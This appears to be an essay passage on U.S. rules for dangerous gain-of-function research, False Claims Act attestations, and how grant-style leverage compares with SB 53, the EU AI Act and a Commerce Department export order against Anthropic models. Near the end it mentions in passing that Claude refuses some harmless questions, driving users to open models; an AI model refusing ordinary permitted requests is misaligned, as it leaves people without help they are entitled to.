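The July 2026 policy is a White House instruction to the agencies that fund research, not a law passed by Congress. The agencies are to write its requirements into every life-science grant and contract, so scientists accept them by taking the money. NIH has governed gene-splicing this way for decades. A draft biosafety policy (NIH, 2026) would keep the agency's rules as a condition of funding but extend them to unmodified germs that cause human disease. Each institution would also have to give NIH a written assurance, valid for four years, that it will comply.

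Rules of this kind can change quickly. In a June 2025 notice, NIH ended support for DGOF projects run by foreign bodies in countries of concern or in places with weak oversight, and suspended support for all other DGOF projects. The notice took effect immediately and covered even collaborations that NIH did not fund, according to a summary by the University of Maine. The change required no legislative vote, so a later administration could reverse it just as quickly.

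The statements that the scientist and her university's contact official must sign carry a further risk. *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026) describes a clause that agencies are to put into every life-science award by 16 January 2027. In it, the recipient confirms that complying with the policy is "material" to the government's decision to pay. The word comes from the False Claims Act, under which anyone who knowingly makes a false statement to get federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim.

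"Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a scientist who signs without thinking about her experiment is at risk, while one who considers it carefully but reaches the wrong conclusion should be safe. The clause doesn't settle every case, because the Supreme Court held in 2016 that a requirement is not material just because the government calls it a condition of payment.

The act also lets a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Harris had found that people involved in reviewing a risky project gain little by raising concerns. The act gives laboratory workers who know that a signed statement is false a financial reason to speak up.

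The other penalties are loss of current funding and up to five years without new federal life-science money. The U.S. government can apply them to the university as well as the scientist, because an agency may treat a researcher's violation as her employer's. A large research university could lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year, most of it for work unrelated to dangerous pathogens. Agencies will probably hesitate to go that far, so the threat is more believable against a single laboratory.

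Scientists can also be punished for failing to recognise that their work has unexpectedly become DGOF research. This gives them a strong reason to keep checking. But the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research is vague, and a scientist who could lose five years of funding for misjudging it may choose another subject.

### Who stays outside

The policy's reach depends on who does the work as well as who pays for it.

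| Who does the work | Who pays | What the 2026 policy requires |
|---|---|---|
| An institution with federal life-science funding | The federal government | Full compliance, including the ban on DGOF research |
| The same institution | A company, a charity or the institution itself | The institution must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research and report it yearly, but is only encouraged to stop it |
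| An American company or institute without federal funding | Private sources | Nothing, though ignoring the policy may count against it if it later wants a federal grant or contract |
| A laboratory abroad | The federal government | No work in countries of concern; elsewhere, risky work only if the agency is satisfied with local oversight |
| A laboratory abroad | Anyone else | Nothing |

Baer considers the second row one of the policy's most consequential features, because one federal grant anywhere in a university makes its privately funded projects subject to the policy too. In 2022, for example, Boston University scientists reported that they had put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an earlier strain of the COVID-19 virus. NIH asked why nobody had consulted it. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH grants had only helped to develop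 the tools. The new policy would have required the university to compare the project with the definitions and report it if it qualified, but would not have prohibited the work.

A company that has never taken federal money does not have to report anything. The government says in a footnote that stopping all DGOF research by American organisations would require a new statute, and it has asked a group of agencies to look at the options. Until Congress acts, a laboratory with only private funding can lawfully do many experiments that no federal agency may support.

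### Guidance that was due in November

The funding agencies had until 17 November 2026 to tell institutions how to apply the policy. In early December there was no public sign that any had done so. CITI Program's *Understanding the New USG Policy for High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a training webinar held in late September, explained the policy's terms without that guidance.

The delay may not be a breach of the policy, which gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance in one passage and 180 in another. The longer period ends on 16 January 2027, which is also the deadline for universities to have their committees, officials and training in place. Agencies that used all 180 days would leave universities no time to act on the guidance.

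Much depends on the guidance because, according to Baer, the policy leaves several matters open, including how thoroughly a university must screen its existing research and what happens to projects that were lawful under the old rules. A university also doesn't know whether its hospital or separately incorporated research foundation counts as part of the same institution.

### Licences, local committees and pathogen law

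Other rules in biology apply regardless of who funds the work. The Dutch government used export law to require a licence before Ron Fouchier could send his bird flu manuscript abroad. His employer, Erasmus Medical Center, obtained one under protest and then went to court. European export rules exempt basic scientific research, but in 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled that this work had a practical aim and did need a licence. An appeal court in Amsterdam set the ruling aside in 2015 because the centre already had its licence and so had nothing to gain from the case. The appeal court did not decide whether the exemption covered the work, and the question is still unsettled for Dutch scientists.

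Germany has relied on persuasion instead of the national law that its Ethics Council wanted. Since 2014, more than 100 institutions have created a committee on the ethics of security-relevant research or named a contact person. The committees can consider projects in any field, including AI, even if they are privately funded. But they mainly advise, so they depend on scientists being willing to seek their advice and heed it.

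The strictest American rules cover the possession of listed pathogens and toxins. Under the Federal Select Agent Program, any laboratory that wants to hold one must register, accept inspections and have its staff vetted by the FBI. In 2007 the programme suspended Texas A&M University's work with these agents after the university failed to report a worker's *Brucella* infection. The university paid a $1 million penalty the next year. The same rules apply to private companies, and the July 2026 policy leaves them in place.

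### What could replace the grant for AI companies

A grant gives the government influence over researchers before their work begins, because they badly want the money. No existing rule for AI companies combines that early influence with a similarly strong incentive.

Voluntary commitments, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, can start early, but companies face little penalty for breaking them. They still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives the public about what it does, though a company can protect itself by making promises too vague to break.

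California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes such promises more binding. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days, and may not retaliate against employees who raise certain safety concerns.

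This is fairly close to the biology policy's system of attestations. The developer writes its own account of the risk, and the state can punish it for false statements or for ignoring its own plan. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a hundredth of the usage credits Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners. The law also gives California no power to block a release. And the computing threshold leaves out nearly all biological AI models. EvolutionaryScale used about 10²⁴ operations to train the largest version of ESM3, a hundredth of the threshold.

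The European Union has more power. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, examine a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

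Access to the European market is the closest thing AI companies have to a grant, because it is worth a lot to them and a regulator can take it away. The main difference is timing, since a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before release and the act exempts much of the research and testing that comes before a model reaches the market. A company could therefore use a dangerous model internally for months before most of these powers applied.

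Governments can also set conditions on what they buy. SecureBio, for example, proposes requiring an independent biology test for any model the federal government uses. Similarly, in 2024 the White House science office told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screen their orders, which put pressure on suppliers without regulating them directly. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from November 2026, advises research organisations to prepare for a newer national policy before its procurement deadlines.

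Governments have less influence over AI companies as buyers, because most of these companies' customers are not governments. A government buyer may also want fewer restrictions on a model, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military uses.

### Is answering a foreigner's question an export?

Export control is the only one of these powers that has taken a leading American model away from the public. The Commerce Department's order of 12 June treated access to a model as an export of it and led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

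Under American export law, showing controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in a company's Boston office counts as an export to France, known as a "deemed export". The Commerce Department can also send a company a confidential "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic, telling it that a particular export now needs a licence.

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in it. The first is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second fits the order badly because the order applied to foreigners everywhere, including citizens of allied countries.

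Both grounds also require an export, and lawyers have mostly doubted that there was one. A user of Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the department explained that potential access to a technology does not count as its release. The department's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, all still on its website, told companies that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress has been considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department had none.

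The department's best reply is that unlimited access eventually gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on the answers. The Stanford group trained Alpaca this way, and Anthropic itself has often complained that Chinese developers do the same.

*Harvard Law Review* answers the copying argument by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but exempts object code, the version that a computer runs. The exemption applies even though engineers can sometimes, with difficulty, reconstruct something like the source code from object code. The risk of copying could also justify limits on customers who send millions of queries, but it is a poor reason for the department to stop a Canadian office worker from sending one.

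Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has raised another possibility, that an individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. This avoids the argument over release, since the user plainly receives the answer. But the department's letter named the two models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

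The critics have the stronger case on the wording of the rules. The order was easiest to justify for Anthropic's foreign employees, at least those who work directly with the weights, and even *Harvard Law Review* accepts that handing over weights is probably a release. Yet Anthropic's foreign staff were among the first people the department exempted.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers and that a model's answers are informational material, which a related law on economic sanctions protects from control. The case was still pending on 30 June, when the department lifted its controls on Fable. That may have left the court with little to decide, as happened in the Dutch case when the licence was granted, although American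 courts sometimes rule anyway if the government could easily repeat its action.

The department could avoid much of the dispute next time by publishing a control based on a model's technical features, which Mayer Brown suggests it could do using an existing category for newly controlled items. Every developer would then know the threshold in advance. The department would still need clear authority over remote access, and only Congress can settle that for certain.

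### Does strict oversight move the work elsewhere?

Opponents of strict rules often warn that the work will move abroad. There is little direct evidence on whether this happens with research on dangerous pathogens. Foreign laboratories published more such research in the years after the 2014 pause, but China and other countries were expanding their biology programmes anyway, so the timing does not show that the pause caused the increase.

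The best evidence from biology concerns embryonic stem cells. In 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to cell lines that already existed, while privately funded work stayed legal. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern reported in 2012 that American output in the field fell 35 to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years or so. Output then recovered, largely through scientists at elite universities and those who worked with foreign partners. By then, money from states and private donors had also become available.

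Something similar could happen with DGOF research, though probably to a lesser extent. Donors and states were eager to support stem cell research because it promised treatments, but few of them will want their names on an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous. The 2026 policy may eventually provide some data, because universities must report privately funded DGOF and potential DGOF research every year, and funding agencies must pass what they learn to the White House. If the number of reported projects rises after the federal ban, some of the work has probably moved to private money. The public may never see the figures, because agencies are to treat the reports as confidential business information where appropriate. The reports also won't include companies that take no federal money, where displaced work would be hardest to notice.

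For AI, the clearest evidence concerns products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new image-capable models from users in the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment. Its main complaint was about the use of personal data for training. It did not move the models' development, which was already mostly in the United States, and it built much the same models as it would have otherwise.

Developers can't relocate easily, because they need large data centres, reliable electricity and a few thousand specialists who are settled where they live. Their users can switch to another model in minutes, including open-weights models that answer some of the harmless questions Claude refuses. A rule that restricts one company's users is therefore likely to drive them elsewhere much sooner than a rule on training would make laboratories relocate. The company can then no longer see what those users do, and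 if they run an open model on their own computers, nobody else can either.
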